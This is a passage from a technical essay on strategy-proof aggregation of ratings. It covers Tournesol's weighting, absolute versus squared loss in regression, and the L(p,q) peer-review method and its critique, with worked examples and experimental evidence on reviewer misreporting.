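The bound applies to each account, but one person can open many accounts. Tournesol therefore gives more weight to accounts with an email address from an organisation that controls who gets one, and to accounts that trusted users vouch for. Other accounts still count, but the extra weight they receive together on any one video can't exceed 2 plus a tenth of the total trusted weight. However many fake accounts someone creates, this extra weight can move $x$ by at most 0.2 plus 0.01 for each unit of trusted weight.

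The whole system doesn't inherit the strategy-proofness of the regularised median. One reason is that Hoang and colleagues soften the pull of scores they are uncertain about. In the version based on the median, a score at distance $d$ from the result pulls with a force of

$$\frac{d}{\sqrt{\Delta^2 + d^2}},$$

where $\Delta$ measures the uncertainty. The force now grows with distance, so exaggeration pays again. Suppose there is one user with full weight, $L = 1$ and $\Delta = 1$. If she wants a 1 and her score is 1, the result is about 0.47. If she can make her score 3 without changing $\Delta$, the result is about 0.90.

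Rescaling gives users another way to manipulate the result. The clipping argument assumes that one person's report doesn't affect anyone else's, but rescaling makes each user's scale depend on other users' scores. Suppose Ana scores videos A and B at 2 and 4, and Ben scores A, B and C at 1, 2 and 3. Ana's gap between A and B is twice Ben's, so a simple rescaling doubles Ben's scores, and his score for C becomes 6. If Ana scores B at 6 instead, her gap is four times his, and his score for C becomes 12, even though Ana never rated C. Tournesol's method combines such ratios across many users in a way that limits each person's effect but doesn't remove it.

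Limited influence is easier to preserve than strategy-proofness. Allouah and colleagues designed a complete rescaling method, Mehestan, and proved that it is $L$-Lipschitz resilient from the original scores to the final ones. Mehestan gives each internal step a resilience of $L/7$, so one person's effects across all the steps add up to at most $L$. They also showed that adding Laplace noise proportional to $L$ makes such a method differentially private, though Tournesol's displayed scores don't have this protection.

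That proof doesn't automatically apply to Tournesol, which uses a modified version of Mehestan. To save computing time, Tournesol sets the common scale from the 100 most active users who have enough trust, then fits everyone else's scores to that scale. Allouah and colleagues warn that when a method relies on a set of reference users, its results often jump when the set changes. Hoang and colleagues prove separate bounds for the trust scores and for the final combination of scores, but limiting a person's effect on individual steps doesn't necessarily limit their effect on the whole system.

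## Which loss function should be minimised on many people's labels?

Fitting a model to many people's labels is another way of pooling them. The organiser chooses a *loss function*, which measures the error between the model's outputs and the labels, and looks for the model with the smallest total error. If the output is a single score, minimising squared error gives the mean of the labels, and minimising absolute error gives the median. But most models give different outputs for different inputs, so one person's label can also change the outputs that other people get.

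The fashion chain Zara, for example, predicts how much stock each shop needs partly from requests by the shop's manager. *Incentive compatible regression learning* (Dekel, Fischer and Procaccia, 2010) cites researchers who believe that managers often requested more than they needed when they thought a popular item might run out.

Suppose three shops of sizes 1, 2 and 3 need 10, 32 and 42 coats. Head office fits a straight line to the managers' requests and sends each shop the number on the line for its size. If it minimises squared error, the shops get 12, 28 and 44 coats. The manager of the middle shop is 4 short, but if he requests 44 instead of 32, the line rises and he gets 32. If head office minimises absolute error, the shops get 10, 26 and 42. The middle manager is 6 short and can't change that by changing his request, because the line through the other two requests has the smallest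 total error whatever he asks for.

### Absolute error with one label per person

In general, person $i$ supplies a label $y_i$ for an input $x_i$, and the organiser picks the function $f$ from some class $\mathcal{F}$ that minimises $\sum_i |y_i - f(x_i)|$. Dekel and colleagues prove that this rule is strategy-proof under four conditions:

- Each person supplies one label and cares only about how close the fitted value $f(x_i)$ is to the label he or she believes is right.
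- The inputs are public, so people can misreport only their labels.
- The class is convex, which means that it contains every weighted average of any two of its functions.
- If several functions have the same total error, the organiser picks the one that minimises some fixed, strictly convex quantity, such as the integral of $f^2$.

The rule also resists manipulation by groups. If a group's misreports change the fitted function, the new function is further from the true label of at least one person who misreported.

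To prove this for a single person, suppose that the fitted value at her input is below her true label $t$. If she raises her report to $t'$, the error of every function that passes below $t$ at her input grows by the same amount, $t' - t$, so the fitted function still does at least as well as all nearby functions. Because the class and the total error are both convex, a function that no nearby function can beat is the best in the whole class, so the fit stays the same. If she lowers her report instead, this favours functions with lower values at her input, so her fitted value can only stay the same or fall.

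The argument fails if the class isn't convex. Suppose an editor may give a paper only a 0 or a 10 and chooses the one with the smaller total absolute error. If three reviewers report 4, 4 and 9, the total is 17 for a 0 and 13 for a 10, so the paper gets a 10. If one of the reviewers who want a 4 reports 0 instead, the totals become 13 and 17, and the paper gets a 0, which she prefers to a 10. Straight lines and increasing functions of one variable each form a convex class, but the functions that a neural network of fixed size can compute generally don't.

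### Squared error and continuity

Squared error lets almost everyone who disagrees with the fit bring it closer to their own label by misreporting. Dekel and colleagues consider losses whose slope increases without limit as the error grows, such as squared error or the error raised to any other power above 1. They show that if the class of functions being fitted is convex and contains one that matches a person's true label at her input, then either the fit already matches her label or she can bring it closer by misreporting. The only classes safe from this manipulation are those that contain a single function or can fit every attainable combination of labels exactly.

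Since there is no limit to how strongly a distant label can pull, a person can move the fitted value in the direction she wants by making a sufficiently extreme report. That report might move the value too far, but continuity helps her manipulate the result. Because the fitted value changes continuously with her report, some less extreme report brings it closer to the value she wants without overshooting.

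Limiting the slope of the loss isn't enough to prevent manipulation. Dekel and colleagues mention $\ln(1+e^d)$, where $d$ is the size of the error, as a loss that their theorem doesn't cover because its slope never exceeds 1. But suppose the model must give everyone the same output, and one person wants 0 while another wants 2. By symmetry, minimising this loss gives 1. If the person who wants 2 reports 4, the output becomes 2, because the slope still increases with $d$, which gives a more distant label more influence.

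### Other strategy-proof fits

*Strategyproof Linear Regression in High Dimensions* (Chen, Podimata and colleagues, 2018) extends the result for absolute error in two ways. The organiser may give people different weights, if these depend only on public information, and may add any convex *regulariser*, a penalty on the function itself, typically used to keep a model simple. The argument above still holds because neither the weights nor the penalty depends on anyone's report.

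Several earlier rules are regularised fits of this kind. Moulin's phantoms act as a penalty added to the total absolute error. For the strict editor's phantoms at 3 and 5, this penalty is $|y-3| + |y-5|$. The regularised median is also a regularised fit, since its quadratic term is a convex penalty.

Chen and colleagues also study rules that don't minimise a total error. Suppose head office divides the shops into a small-shop group and a large-shop group, and chooses the line for which the median error is zero in each group, counting errors above the line as positive and errors below it as negative. Two different lines cross at most once, so one lies entirely above the other over at least one group. If misreports raise the line over a whole group, the median error there can be zero only if some manager whose need was on or below the old line requested more. That manager is now further from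 what he needs. The rule is therefore strategy-proof, even against managers who misreport together. Chen and colleagues generalise it to any number of input variables, and give counterexamples to an earlier claim by Perote and Perote-Peña that a broader family of such rules is strategy-proof.

They also show what every strategy-proof regression rule has in common. While the other reports stay fixed, there are two limits $\ell_i$ and $h_i$ such that person $i$'s fitted value is

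$$f(x_i) = \operatorname{med}(y_i, \ell_i, h_i).$$

Chen and colleagues, like Jennings and colleagues, require honest reporting to be best even for people with lopsided preferences, so each person's fitted value changes continuously with their own report.

The function as a whole can still jump. Suppose there are two shops, and each gets 0 coats if the other shop's manager requests fewer than 5, and 10 coats otherwise. Head office draws the line through these two values. Neither manager can affect his own supply, so the rule is strategy-proof, but a manager who changes his request from 4.9 to 5.1 makes the line jump at the other shop.

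A strategy-proof fit can have a much larger squared error than the best available fit. Chen and colleagues prove that for any group of four or more people, there are inputs for which no strategy-proof rule can guarantee less than twice the minimum error. In their example, one person has a positive label $Y$ and an input far from the others, whose labels are all 0. They choose her input so that the smallest possible squared error is $Y^2/2$, while any line through her point has a squared error of at least $Y^2$. By the formula above, her fitted value can't exceed some limit $h$. If $h$ is positive, the line must pass through her point when her label is $Y = h$, so the error is at least twice the minimum. If $h$ is zero or negative, a label of 1 leaves an error of at least 1 at her point alone, which is at least twice the minimum of $1/2$.

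Minimising absolute error gives a much weaker guarantee. With $n$ people, the resulting squared error is at most $n$ times the minimum. Chen and colleagues leave open whether another strategy-proof rule does better.

### When one person supplies several labels

The theorem assumes that each person cares about a single fitted value, which excludes many uses of human feedback. Dekel and colleagues give the example of experts who rate web pages to train a search engine. An expert who loves animals might give the car maker Jaguar's website an unfairly low score for the query "Jaguar" to raise the ranking of pages about the cat. The theorem doesn't cover her because she cares about how the engine ranks other pages.

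Even people who care only about their own labels can gain by misreporting if they supply more than one. Suppose a model must give every paper the same score. One reviewer thinks that her three papers deserve 2, 2 and 8, and another thinks that his two papers both deserve 8. Minimising absolute error gives the median of all five labels, which is 8, so the first reviewer's total error, measured against her true opinions, is 12. If she reports 2 for all three papers, the median falls to 2 and that error falls to 6.

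Payments can largely remove the incentive to misreport labels. Dekel and colleagues show that if each person's payment depends on how well the model fits everyone else's labels, then with enough data it is very likely that nobody can gain more than a small amount by misreporting. This holds for any loss function. For some simple classes of functions, they also give an approximately strategy-proof rule that needs no payments. The rule's total absolute error is at most about three times the minimum, and they show that no such rule can guarantee a smaller factor. For richer classes, they give evidence that no comparable rule exists.

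### Learning how a community weighs criteria

Peer reviewers usually supply several labels each. They also disagree about how much each criterion should count towards the overall recommendation, so a paper's acceptance can depend on whether its reviewers care more about novelty or about thorough experiments. Scholars of peer review call this *commensuration bias*.

The organisers of AAAI 2013, an artificial intelligence conference, tried to remove this bias with detailed instructions. Reviewers scored papers from 1 to 6 on eight criteria, and the organisers told them to strongly accept a paper that had "a 5 or 6 in some category, no 1 in any category". A clearly written but dull paper could meet this standard, and many reviewers ignored the instructions.

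In *Loss Functions, Axioms, and Peer Review*, Noothigattu, Shah and Procaccia (2018) propose learning the weighting from the reviews instead. Reviewer $i$ gives paper $a$ a list of criteria scores $x_{ia}$ and an overall recommendation $y_{ia}$. Noothigattu and colleagues assume that each reviewer maps scores to recommendations by a *monotone* function, meaning that a paper that scores at least as high as another on every criterion never gets a lower recommendation. They fit a single monotone function to all the reviews, apply it to the criteria scores in each review, and use the results in place of the reviewers' own recommendations. Fitting a separate function for each reviewer would be unreliable, because most reviewers read only a few papers.

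The fitted function $\hat f$ minimises the *$L(p,q)$ loss*

$$\left\{\sum_i \left[\,\sum_{a \in P(i)} |y_{ia} - f(x_{ia})|^p\right]^{q/p}\right\}^{1/q}$$

over all monotone functions $f$, where $P(i)$ is the set of papers that reviewer $i$ read. If several functions have the same loss, the organiser picks the one with the smallest sum of squared outputs, $\sum_i \sum_{a \in P(i)} f(x_{ia})^2$.

The number $p$ determines how the errors for one reviewer combine into a total, and $q$ determines how the reviewers' totals combine. Each can be any number from 1 upwards, or infinite. For a reviewer whose recommendations differ from the function's outputs by 3 and 4, the total is 7 if $p = 1$, 5 if $p = 2$, and 4 if $p$ is infinite, in which case only the largest error counts. Likewise, a larger $q$ gives more weight to the reviewers whom the function fits worst. If $p = q$, the loss does not depend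 on which reviewer wrote which review.

### Three axioms

No one knows the correct recommendation for a paper, so Noothigattu and colleagues can't choose $p$ and $q$ by testing which values give the most accurate results. They instead require the method to satisfy three axioms:

- *Consensus*: if all reviewers give a paper the same recommendation, the fitted function gives it that recommendation too.
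- *Efficiency*: if paper $a$'s recommendations, listed in order, are each at least as high as paper $b$'s in the same position, then $a$'s fitted score is at least as high as $b$'s. This is not the same as Pareto efficiency.
- *Strategy-proofness*: no reviewer can bring the list of fitted scores for all the papers closer to their own list of recommendations by misreporting those recommendations.

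They measure closeness by straight-line distance, but their theorem also holds for other standard measures, such as the total absolute difference or the largest difference.

The theorem is that $L(p,q)$ aggregation satisfies all three axioms if and only if $p = q = 1$. It assumes that every reviewer reads every paper and that all reviewers give a paper the same criteria scores, so they disagree only about the overall recommendation. The method can run without these assumptions, but the theorem then doesn't guarantee that it satisfies the axioms.

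Under the assumptions, each paper has a single list of criteria scores $x_a$, and the loss for $p = q = 1$ is

$$\sum_a \sum_i |y_{ia} - f(x_a)|.$$

If the organiser could choose each paper's fitted score freely, the best choice would be the median of its recommendations. The function must also be monotone, and the medians meet this requirement. If paper $a$ scores at least as high as paper $b$ on every criterion, each reviewer recommends $a$ at least as highly as $b$, so $a$'s median is at least as high. With an even number of reviewers and no negative scores, the tie-breaking rule picks the lower of the two middle recommendations.

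The method therefore reduces to taking the median for each paper separately, which satisfies all three axioms. Because this is a coordinate-wise median, two reviewers who feel strongly about different papers can still both gain by trading concessions.

### What goes wrong for other values of p and q

If $q$ is greater than 1, the method isn't strategy-proof, whatever the value of $p$. Suppose there is one paper, and one reviewer thinks it deserves a 1 while another thinks it deserves a 0. If both report honestly, the fitted score is 0.5. If the reviewer who wants a 1 reports 2 instead, the fitted score becomes 1.

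If $q = 1$ and $p$ is greater than 1 but finite, the method violates efficiency. Suppose neither of two papers is at least as good as the other on every criterion, so monotonicity imposes no constraint. Three reviewers give them recommendations of (2, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0). Sorted from highest to lowest, the first paper's recommendations are 2, 0 and 0, and the second's are 1, 0 and 0, so efficiency requires the first to score at least as high as the second. But for $p = 2$, the fitted scores are about 0.25 for the first paper and 0.30 for the second.

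With these values, the fitted scores are the geometric median of the three reviewers' lists, so this version isn't strategy-proof either. The first reviewer's pull has a fixed strength, and it moves the first paper's score up and the second paper's score down. If she raises her recommendation for the first paper from 2 to a very large number, almost all of her pull goes towards raising that paper's score, and little is left to hold the second paper's score down. The fitted scores approach 0.29 and 0.5, so the change mostly benefits the second paper.

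The remaining case, with $q = 1$ and $p$ infinite, violates consensus. Suppose two reviewers give two such papers recommendations of (0, 1) and (2, 1). Fitted scores of (1, 1) give each reviewer a largest error of 1, for a total of 2. Fitted scores of (0.5, 0.5) give largest errors of 0.5 and 1.5, which also total 2, and no scores give a smaller total. The tie-breaking rule picks (0.5, 0.5) because its sum of squares is smaller, so the second paper gets a 0.5 even though both reviewers recommended a 1. A different tie-breaking rule could pick (1, 1), but Noothigattu and colleagues show that several other natural rules also fail.

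The three axioms single out $p = q = 1$ only within the $L(p,q)$ family. Under the same assumptions, giving every paper its lowest recommendation also satisfies all three, though few organisers would want this rule. Squared error ($p = q = 2$) gives each paper the mean of its recommendations, which satisfies consensus and efficiency and fails only strategy-proofness. An organiser who trusts the reviewers to be honest therefore has no reason from these axioms to prefer the median.

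### The method on real reviews

Noothigattu and colleagues applied the method with $p = q = 1$ to 9,197 reviews from IJCAI 2017, another artificial intelligence conference. The reviews came from 1,725 reviewers and covered 2,380 of the 2,540 submitted papers. Reviewers scored each paper from 1 to 10 on originality, relevance, significance, writing quality and technical quality, and gave an overall recommendation on the same scale.

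On average, the fitted function differed from a reviewer's recommendations by 0.47 points per paper. Technical quality and significance had a strong and roughly linear effect on the fitted recommendation. Writing and relevance mattered mainly when they were very good or very bad.

To compare the method with the conference's decisions, Noothigattu and colleagues replaced each recommendation with the function's output and took the median for each paper. The conference had accepted 649 of the papers in the dataset, or 27.27 per cent, so the researchers selected the same number of papers, choosing those with the highest medians. The two sets overlapped by 79.2 per cent, so the method would have replaced about 135 of the accepted papers. A random selection would have overlapped by about 27 per cent.

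This shows that the method broadly agrees with the conference's decisions, but not which selection was better. Noothigattu and colleagues believe theirs was, because it reflects the opinion of the whole community, but they had no independent measure of the papers' quality. They also don't report how well a simple ranking by the reviewers' original recommendations would have matched the decisions, so the differences could come from the fitted function, the use of the median, or anything else that influenced the decisions.

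Changing the loss function alone changed many of the selected papers. The selection for $p = q = 1$ overlapped 88.0 per cent with the selection for $p = q = 2$ and 82.1 per cent with the selection for $p = q = 3$. The latter is not much more than its overlap with the conference's decisions. Changing $q$ had more effect than changing $p$. Raising $q$ from 1 to 2 with $p = 1$ reduced the overlap to 87.5 per cent, while raising $p$ from 1 to 2 with $q = 1$ reduced it to 96.1 per cent.

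The IJCAI data can't show whether the method discourages misreporting, since the reviewers wrote their reviews before anyone applied it. The theorem doesn't settle the question either, because each reviewer read only a few of the papers and gave their own criteria scores.

The organisers of AAAI 2022 later used the method to "identify reviews with significant commensuration bias", according to a survey quoted by Barceló, Duarte and colleagues (2022) in *No Agreement Without Loss*. The theorem is about replacing every recommendation with a fitted one, so it doesn't cover this search for unusual reviews. It also assumes that all reviewers give a paper the same criteria scores, but a reviewer who wants to avoid attention can adjust their criteria scores to match their recommendation. Barceló and colleagues show that without this assumption, the method is neither strategy-proof nor continuous.

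## Does that loss function still work when reviewers score the criteria differently?

Barceló and colleagues criticise the $L(p,q)$ method with $p = q = 1$ because it can give equal scores to papers that reviewers rated differently, even when the assumptions of its theorem hold. They also object that if reviewers disagree on the criteria scores, a tiny change in one of those scores can make a paper's result jump.

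### Ties between unequal papers

Suppose four reviewers recommend 8, 8, 3 and 8 for one paper and 8, 8, 9 and 8 for another. The median is 8 for both, but Barceló and colleagues think the second paper should score higher. One paper *strictly dominates* another if, when each paper's recommendations are sorted from lowest to highest, its recommendation is at least as high in every position and higher in at least one. Their *consistency* axiom requires efficiency and also that a paper score strictly higher than any paper it strictly dominates. Here the sorted lists are 3, 8, 8, 8 and 8, 8, 8, 9, so the median violates consistency.

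The mean satisfies it, with scores of 6.75 and 8.25. Barceló and colleagues prove that every $L(p,q)$ loss with $p = q > 1$ does too. When $p = q$, the loss splits into a separate sum $\sum_i |y_{ia} - s|^p$ for each paper. When $p > 1$, each recommendation's pull on the score $s$ grows with its distance from $s$, so raising any one recommendation raises $s$.

Barceló and colleagues describe the example as a clear preference for the second paper, but three of the four reviewers rate the papers equally. Only the third reviewer prefers the second paper, and if he gave the first a 3 because a rival wrote it, the editor would be glad that his score doesn't affect the median. Their other example makes the point better. Three reviewers recommend 3, 1 and 4 for one paper and 2, 3 and 9 for another. Two of the three prefer the second paper, one of them by 5 points, but both papers have a median of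 3.

### Why consistency conflicts with strategy-proofness

Barceló and colleagues prove that no continuous rule with consensus and consistency is strategy-proof. The mean illustrates the conflict. Suppose two reviewers read papers a and b, each better than the other on some criterion, so monotonicity doesn't restrict the recommendations. Reviewer 1 thinks both papers deserve a 5. Reviewer 2 recommends a 6 for a and a 5 for b. If reviewer 1 is honest, a scores 5.5 and b scores 5. If she reports a 4 for a instead, both papers score 5, as she wants.

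In the general proof, the two reviewers recommend 4 and 6 for a, and both recommend the same number $c$ for b, so b scores $c$ by consensus. When $c = 4$, a strictly dominates b and scores higher, and the reverse holds when $c = 6$. As $c$ rises from 4 to 6, a continuous rule must give the two papers equal scores at some $c$ in between, where both score $c$. For the mean, this value is 5.

Suppose, with the same $c$, that reviewer 1 thinks both papers deserve $c$, while reviewer 2 still recommends 6 for a and $c$ for b. If reviewer 1 is honest, a has recommendations of $c$ and 6 and strictly dominates b, so it scores more than $c$. If she reports a 4 for a instead, both papers score $c$, as she thinks they should. She gains by misreporting, so the rule is not strategy-proof.

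The assumption of continuity may be unnecessary, because a rule with consensus is unanimous, and every unanimous strategy-proof rule in Euclidean space is continuous. Neither Jia nor Barceló and colleagues draw this inference, and it doesn't quite fit the setting. The theorem behind it assumes that people can report any point in the space, while Barceló and colleagues limit recommendations to a scale from 0 to 10.

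A direct argument, also not in either paper, covers the limited scale. Suppose a rule had consensus, consistency and strategy-proofness. If both reviewers recommend a 5 for b, then b scores 5 whatever they say about a. The score of a then follows a unanimous, strategy-proof rule on a line, and such a rule leaves no gaps in either reviewer's menu.

- If the reviewers recommend 5 and 6 for a, consistency puts its score above 5. Reviewer 1 wants a 5, so this must be the closest score on her menu. Since the menu has no gaps, all of it lies above 5. Recommendations of 4 and 6 must therefore also give a score above 5.
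- If the reviewers recommend 4 and 5 for a, consistency puts its score below 5. By the same reasoning, reviewer 2's whole menu lies below 5, so recommendations of 4 and 6 must give a score below 5.

These conclusions contradict each other, so no rule satisfies all three axioms, whether or not it is continuous.

An organiser can still come close to strategy-proofness by using a score that is 99 per cent median and 1 per cent mean. This blend satisfies consensus and consistency, and it gives the two papers in the opening example scores of about 7.99 and 8.00. The score is never more than 0.1 from the median, so no reviewer can gain more than 0.2 on any paper by misreporting. But such small differences decide the order of papers with equal medians, so a reviewer who cares which of those papers the conference accepts still has a reason to exaggerate.

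### What fails when criteria scores differ

Referees also differ in how generously they score. Barceló and colleagues cite a study of a radiology journal that called referees who consistently gave low scores "assassins" and those who consistently gave high ones "zealots". When reviewers give the same paper different criteria scores, the fitted function can return a different value for each review, and the organiser must combine these values. Noothigattu and colleagues leave this step open, noting that conferences typically average the values. Barceló and colleagues minimise the same loss again, which for $p = q = 1$ means taking the median of the fitted values, or the lower middle one if their number is even.

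One criterion and two reviewers are enough to break consensus:

| | Paper a | Paper b |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer 1 | criterion 1, recommendation 4 | criterion 2, recommendation 8 |
| Reviewer 2 | criterion 3, recommendation 4 | criterion 4, recommendation 8 |

Both reviewers recommend an 8 for b. The recommendations at criterion scores of 2 and 3 are 8 and 4, but a monotone function can't return more for a 2 than for a 3. The total error is smallest when the function returns the same value for both, anywhere from 4 to 8, and the tie-breaking rule picks 4. The fitted values for b are therefore 4 and 8, and the paper scores 4.

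Reviewer 2 can correct this by misreporting her opinion of the other paper, a, and recommending an 8 for it. The recommendations then no longer conflict with monotonicity, and b scores 8. The fitted values for a are now 4 and 8, so a still scores 4, and both papers have the scores she wants. The method thus fails strategy-proofness even if reviewers report all criteria scores honestly.

Efficiency fails too. Suppose three reviewers recommend 1, 4 and 6 respectively for each of two papers, a and b, so efficiency requires the papers to receive equal scores. Reviewers 1 and 2 give paper a the same criteria scores, and reviewer 1 also gives those scores to paper b. No other criteria scores are comparable. The function must return a single value for the three reviews with identical criteria scores, and their recommendations are 1, 4 and 1, so the value is 1. The fitted values are then 1, 1 and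 6 for paper a and 1, 4 and 6 for paper b, so paper a scores 1 and paper b scores 4.

The failures of consensus and efficiency are less damaging than they look, because the method is meant to override recommendations that don't match the criteria scores. Barceló and colleagues accept that axioms ignoring those scores are not a fair test of the method, so they restate both axioms. The new consensus axiom applies only if all reviewers agree on a paper's criteria scores as well as its recommendation, and the new efficiency axiom only if one paper is at least as good as the other on both. With $p = q = 1$, the method satisfies both new axioms.

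Consistency restated in the same way fails even for the losses that satisfied the original version. Suppose reviewer 1's criterion score and recommendation are (3, 2) for paper a and (2, 1) for paper b, and reviewer 2's are (2, 3) for paper a and (1, 2) for paper b. Both reviewers give paper a the higher criterion score and the higher recommendation. But the two reviews with a criterion score of 2 have recommendations of 1 and 3, and squared error replaces both with 2. All four fitted values are then 2, and the papers tie. Switching to squared error therefore doesn't always prevent such ties when reviewers disagree on the criteria.

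### How a tiny change can double a score

Barceló and colleagues also prove that the method is not continuous in the criteria scores. The following case has the same pattern as the one in their proof, with $p = q = 1$ and a single criterion:

| | Paper a | Paper b |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer 1 | criterion 2, recommendation 4 | criterion 4.99, recommendation 8 |
| Reviewer 2 | criterion 5, recommendation 4 | criterion 2, recommendation 4 |
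| Reviewer 3 | criterion 5, recommendation 4 | criterion 7, recommendation 8 |

The function must not return more for 4.99 than for 5. Reviewer 1 recommends an 8 at 4.99, but reviewers 2 and 3 both recommend a 4 at 5. Returning 4 at both points gives a total error of 4, while returning 8 at both would give a total error of 8, so the function returns 4 at both. The fitted values for b are 4, 4 and 8, so b scores 4.

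Now suppose reviewer 1 reports 5.01 instead of 4.99. The function must return at least as much for 5.01 as for 5. The recommendations already meet this condition, so the function matches all of them exactly. The fitted values for paper b become 8, 4 and 8, and b scores 8. Paper a scores 4 in both cases. Reviewer 1 thinks a deserves 4 and b deserves 8, so she gets the result she wants by changing one criterion score by 0.02.

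The jump occurs because the criteria scores affect the fit only through their order, which determines the monotonicity constraints and therefore which functions are allowed. If reviewer 1 had reported 2.01 instead of 4.99, b would still have scored 4, because the order would be the same. When the criteria scores change, the result therefore either stays the same or jumps.

Changes in the recommendations don't cause such jumps. If the criteria scores stay fixed, so do the constraints, and the fitted values move gradually. For example, if reviewers 2 and 3 recommend 4.1 for a instead of 4, b's score rises from 4 to 4.1. The theorem that links continuity to a convex range doesn't apply to the jump caused by changing a criterion score, because it concerns reports of the result a person wants, and a criterion score isn't one.

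With squared error and averaging, the same change raises b's score from 5.78 to 6.67 and lowers a's from 4.89 to 4, so the choice of $p = q = 1$ doesn't explain the problem either. The score of b can also jump without anyone changing their review of b. If reviewers 2 and 3 had given a criterion score of 4.98 instead of 5 to a, b would also have scored 8. Barceló and colleagues find this especially disturbing because the method was supposed to make peer review less arbitrary.

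### How much this matters at real conferences

The problem remains at the many conferences that accept only whole numbers, where nobody can change a criterion score by 0.02. In the example above, changing reviewer 1's criterion score from 5 to 6 also raises b's score from 4 to 8. How likely this is depends on how many reviews share the same criteria scores. The machine learning conference ICLR asks for whole numbers from 1 to 4 on three criteria, which allows 64 combinations. Kitch and Shah (2026), in *Learning What Evaluators Value*, analyse 75,859 reviews from ICLR 2026, an average of almost 1,200 per combination, so one review can hardly change the fitted function there. The five ten-point criteria of IJCAI 2017 allow 100,000 combinations, more than ten times the number of reviews in the IJCAI dataset, so a single review is likely to matter more.

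Even if the function stays the same, a reviewer who changes a criterion score changes the fitted value for her own review. In the function that Kitch and Shah fitted to the ICLR data, raising one criterion by one point adds an average of about 0.4 points to the overall rating if the other criteria are at 1 or 2, and about 1.2 points if they are at 3 or 4. On the rating scale of 0 to 10, these increases are much smaller than the jump in the example, but they could still decide some papers. Using a simple model that accepts the papers with the highest average ratings, Kitch and Shah find that one reviewer could reverse the decision on 38 per cent of submissions by changing a rating by 2 points.

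The consequences also depend on what the organisers do with the fitted values. The AAAI 2022 organisers used them to find reviews that needed a closer look. Gouk and Shah, in *Mitigating Subjectivity in Peer Review via Artificial Intelligence*, report that in 177 reviews the recommendation differed from the fitted value by at least 2 points on a 10-point scale, and in one case by 7. The organisers notified the people handling those papers, whose role was like that of an associate editor. A jump in the fitted value would then affect which reviews lead to a notice, and a paper's fate only indirectly. In the example with three reviewers, reviewer 1's recommendation for b is 4 points above the fitted value if she reports 4.99, but equal to it if she reports 5.01, so a change of 0.02 would prevent a notice about her review.

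### A linear alternative

Barceló and colleagues sketch a variant without these jumps. It replaces the monotone function with a linear one and works in three steps:

1. Fit a separate linear function $c_0 + c_1 x_1 + \dots + c_d x_d$ to each reviewer's recommendations, with no negative coefficients.
2. Combine the reviewers' lists of coefficients into one list by minimising an $L(p,q)$ loss. For $p = q = 2$, this means averaging them.
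3. Combine the criteria scores that the reviewers gave each paper in the same way, and apply the combined function to them.

Barceló and colleagues argue that if $p$ and $q$ are finite and greater than 1, each step has a single best solution, which changes gradually with the data. With $p = q = 2$, paper b in the earlier example scores about 5.45 whether reviewer 1 reports 4.99 or 5.01. The variant also satisfies the restated version of consistency if every criterion matters to at least one reviewer.

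But the variant no longer satisfies consensus, because a linear function can't reproduce every pattern of recommendations. Suppose all reviewers give three papers criterion scores of 2, 5 and 8 and recommendations of 2, 8 and 8. The best linear fit under squared error is $1 + x$, so the papers score 3, 6 and 9 instead of the 2, 8 and 8 that every reviewer recommended.

The variant isn't strategy-proof either. Barceló and colleagues expect this by analogy with their proof about consistent rules, but that proof relies on consensus, which the variant lacks. The following example proves it instead. Suppose two reviewers both give two papers criterion scores of 4 and 6. Reviewer 1 recommends 4 and 6, which corresponds to the function $x$. Reviewer 2 recommends 6 and 8, which corresponds to $2 + x$. Averaging the coefficients gives $1 + x$, so the papers score 5 and 7. If reviewer 2 recommends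 8 and 10 instead, the average becomes $2 + x$, and the papers get the scores she wants, 6 and 8.

The argument for continuity doesn't cover a reviewer who reads only a few papers, because many linear functions fit her recommendations equally well. With five criteria, a linear function has six coefficients, so five papers are too few to determine it. About 40 per cent of the reviewers in the IJCAI dataset read five papers or fewer.

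Reviewers also don't seem to weigh criteria linearly. Kitch and Shah fit a monotone function by squared error and add a penalty that pulls it towards the nearest linear function. They try penalties of different strengths and keep the one that best predicts reviews not used in the fit. For ICLR 2026, the best strength was zero, and the fully linear function predicted worst. But a linear fit may be only modestly less accurate. On hotel ratings from Tripadvisor, their method's prediction error was 8 to 12 per cent lower than a linear fit's.

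The penalty could reduce the size of the jumps. But a function with a finite penalty must still be monotone, so the order of the criteria scores determines which functions are allowed. Barceló and colleagues present the linear variant only as a proof of concept.

### Use of the method since the critique

Barceló and colleagues published their critique at the European Conference on Artificial Intelligence in 2023. Noothigattu and colleagues, who designed the original method, don't appear to have replied, and researchers have continued to use it. *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews* (2023), a set of experiments on how people judge the quality of reviews, uses the loss with $p = q = 1$ and cites their theory as the reason, but only to measure how much evaluators differ in weighing criteria. Evaluators who don't know about the measurement have no reason to manipulate it, so strategy-proofness matters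 little there.

Kitch and Shah report that several AI conferences and some admissions processes have used the original method. Shah helped design that method, but their paper discusses it without mentioning the critique. They chose squared error for their own method because they want to estimate reviewers' preferences accurately, and they argue that this may not require the axioms. In a simplified model of ICLR 2026, they estimate that removing the differences in how reviewers weigh criteria would change nearly 16 per cent of decisions. If a conference acted on the corrected scores, reviewers would have a reason to manipulate them, and squared error would not prevent that.

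## Do people misreport in practice, and what stops them?

People misreport in experiments that reward it. Most of the evidence comes from peer assessment, where reviewers compete with the people they review. Taking the median score doesn't stop these reviewers from misreporting, because they aren't trying to bring the score closer to their own opinion.

### Reviewers who compete with authors

Balietti, Goldstone and Helbing (2016), in *Peer review and competition in the art exhibition game*, studied this with a game modelled on scientific publishing. The 144 participants drew pictures on a computer instead of writing papers, and submitted them to exhibitions instead of journals. In each round they also scored three other people's pictures from 0 to 10, without knowing who had drawn them. Pictures with high scores went on display and earned money for their creators. Each displayed picture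 earned a fixed sum in one condition, while in the competitive condition the successful creators shared the reward.

Competition led to more unfair reviews and less agreement between reviewers. In The Conversation's *Here's how competition makes peer review more unfair*, one of the researchers explains that a reviewer and an author who chose the same exhibition were direct rivals, and that some reviewers deliberately marked their rivals down. Because the game ranked pictures by their mean score, a reviewer who cared only about his own picture's rank did best to give every other picture the lowest possible score, as *Catch Me if I Can* (Stelmakh, Shah and Singh, 2020) points out.

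The researchers also collected 23,627 ratings of the pictures from people outside the game. Competition made the pictures more varied and innovative, but not significantly more creative. Reviewers rejected more pictures under competition, but the displayed ones were no better on average because reviewers also rejected more good pictures.

Misreporting can also raise scores. *Reciprocity in Peer Assessments* (Li, Louis and colleagues, 2024) reports a preregistered online experiment in which participants who reviewed each other inflated their scores more than those who reviewed someone who did not review them. When one reviewed before the other, a notable share of those who went first inflated their scores as much as they could. Those who went second responded to the score they had received, but only if the reviews were mutual.

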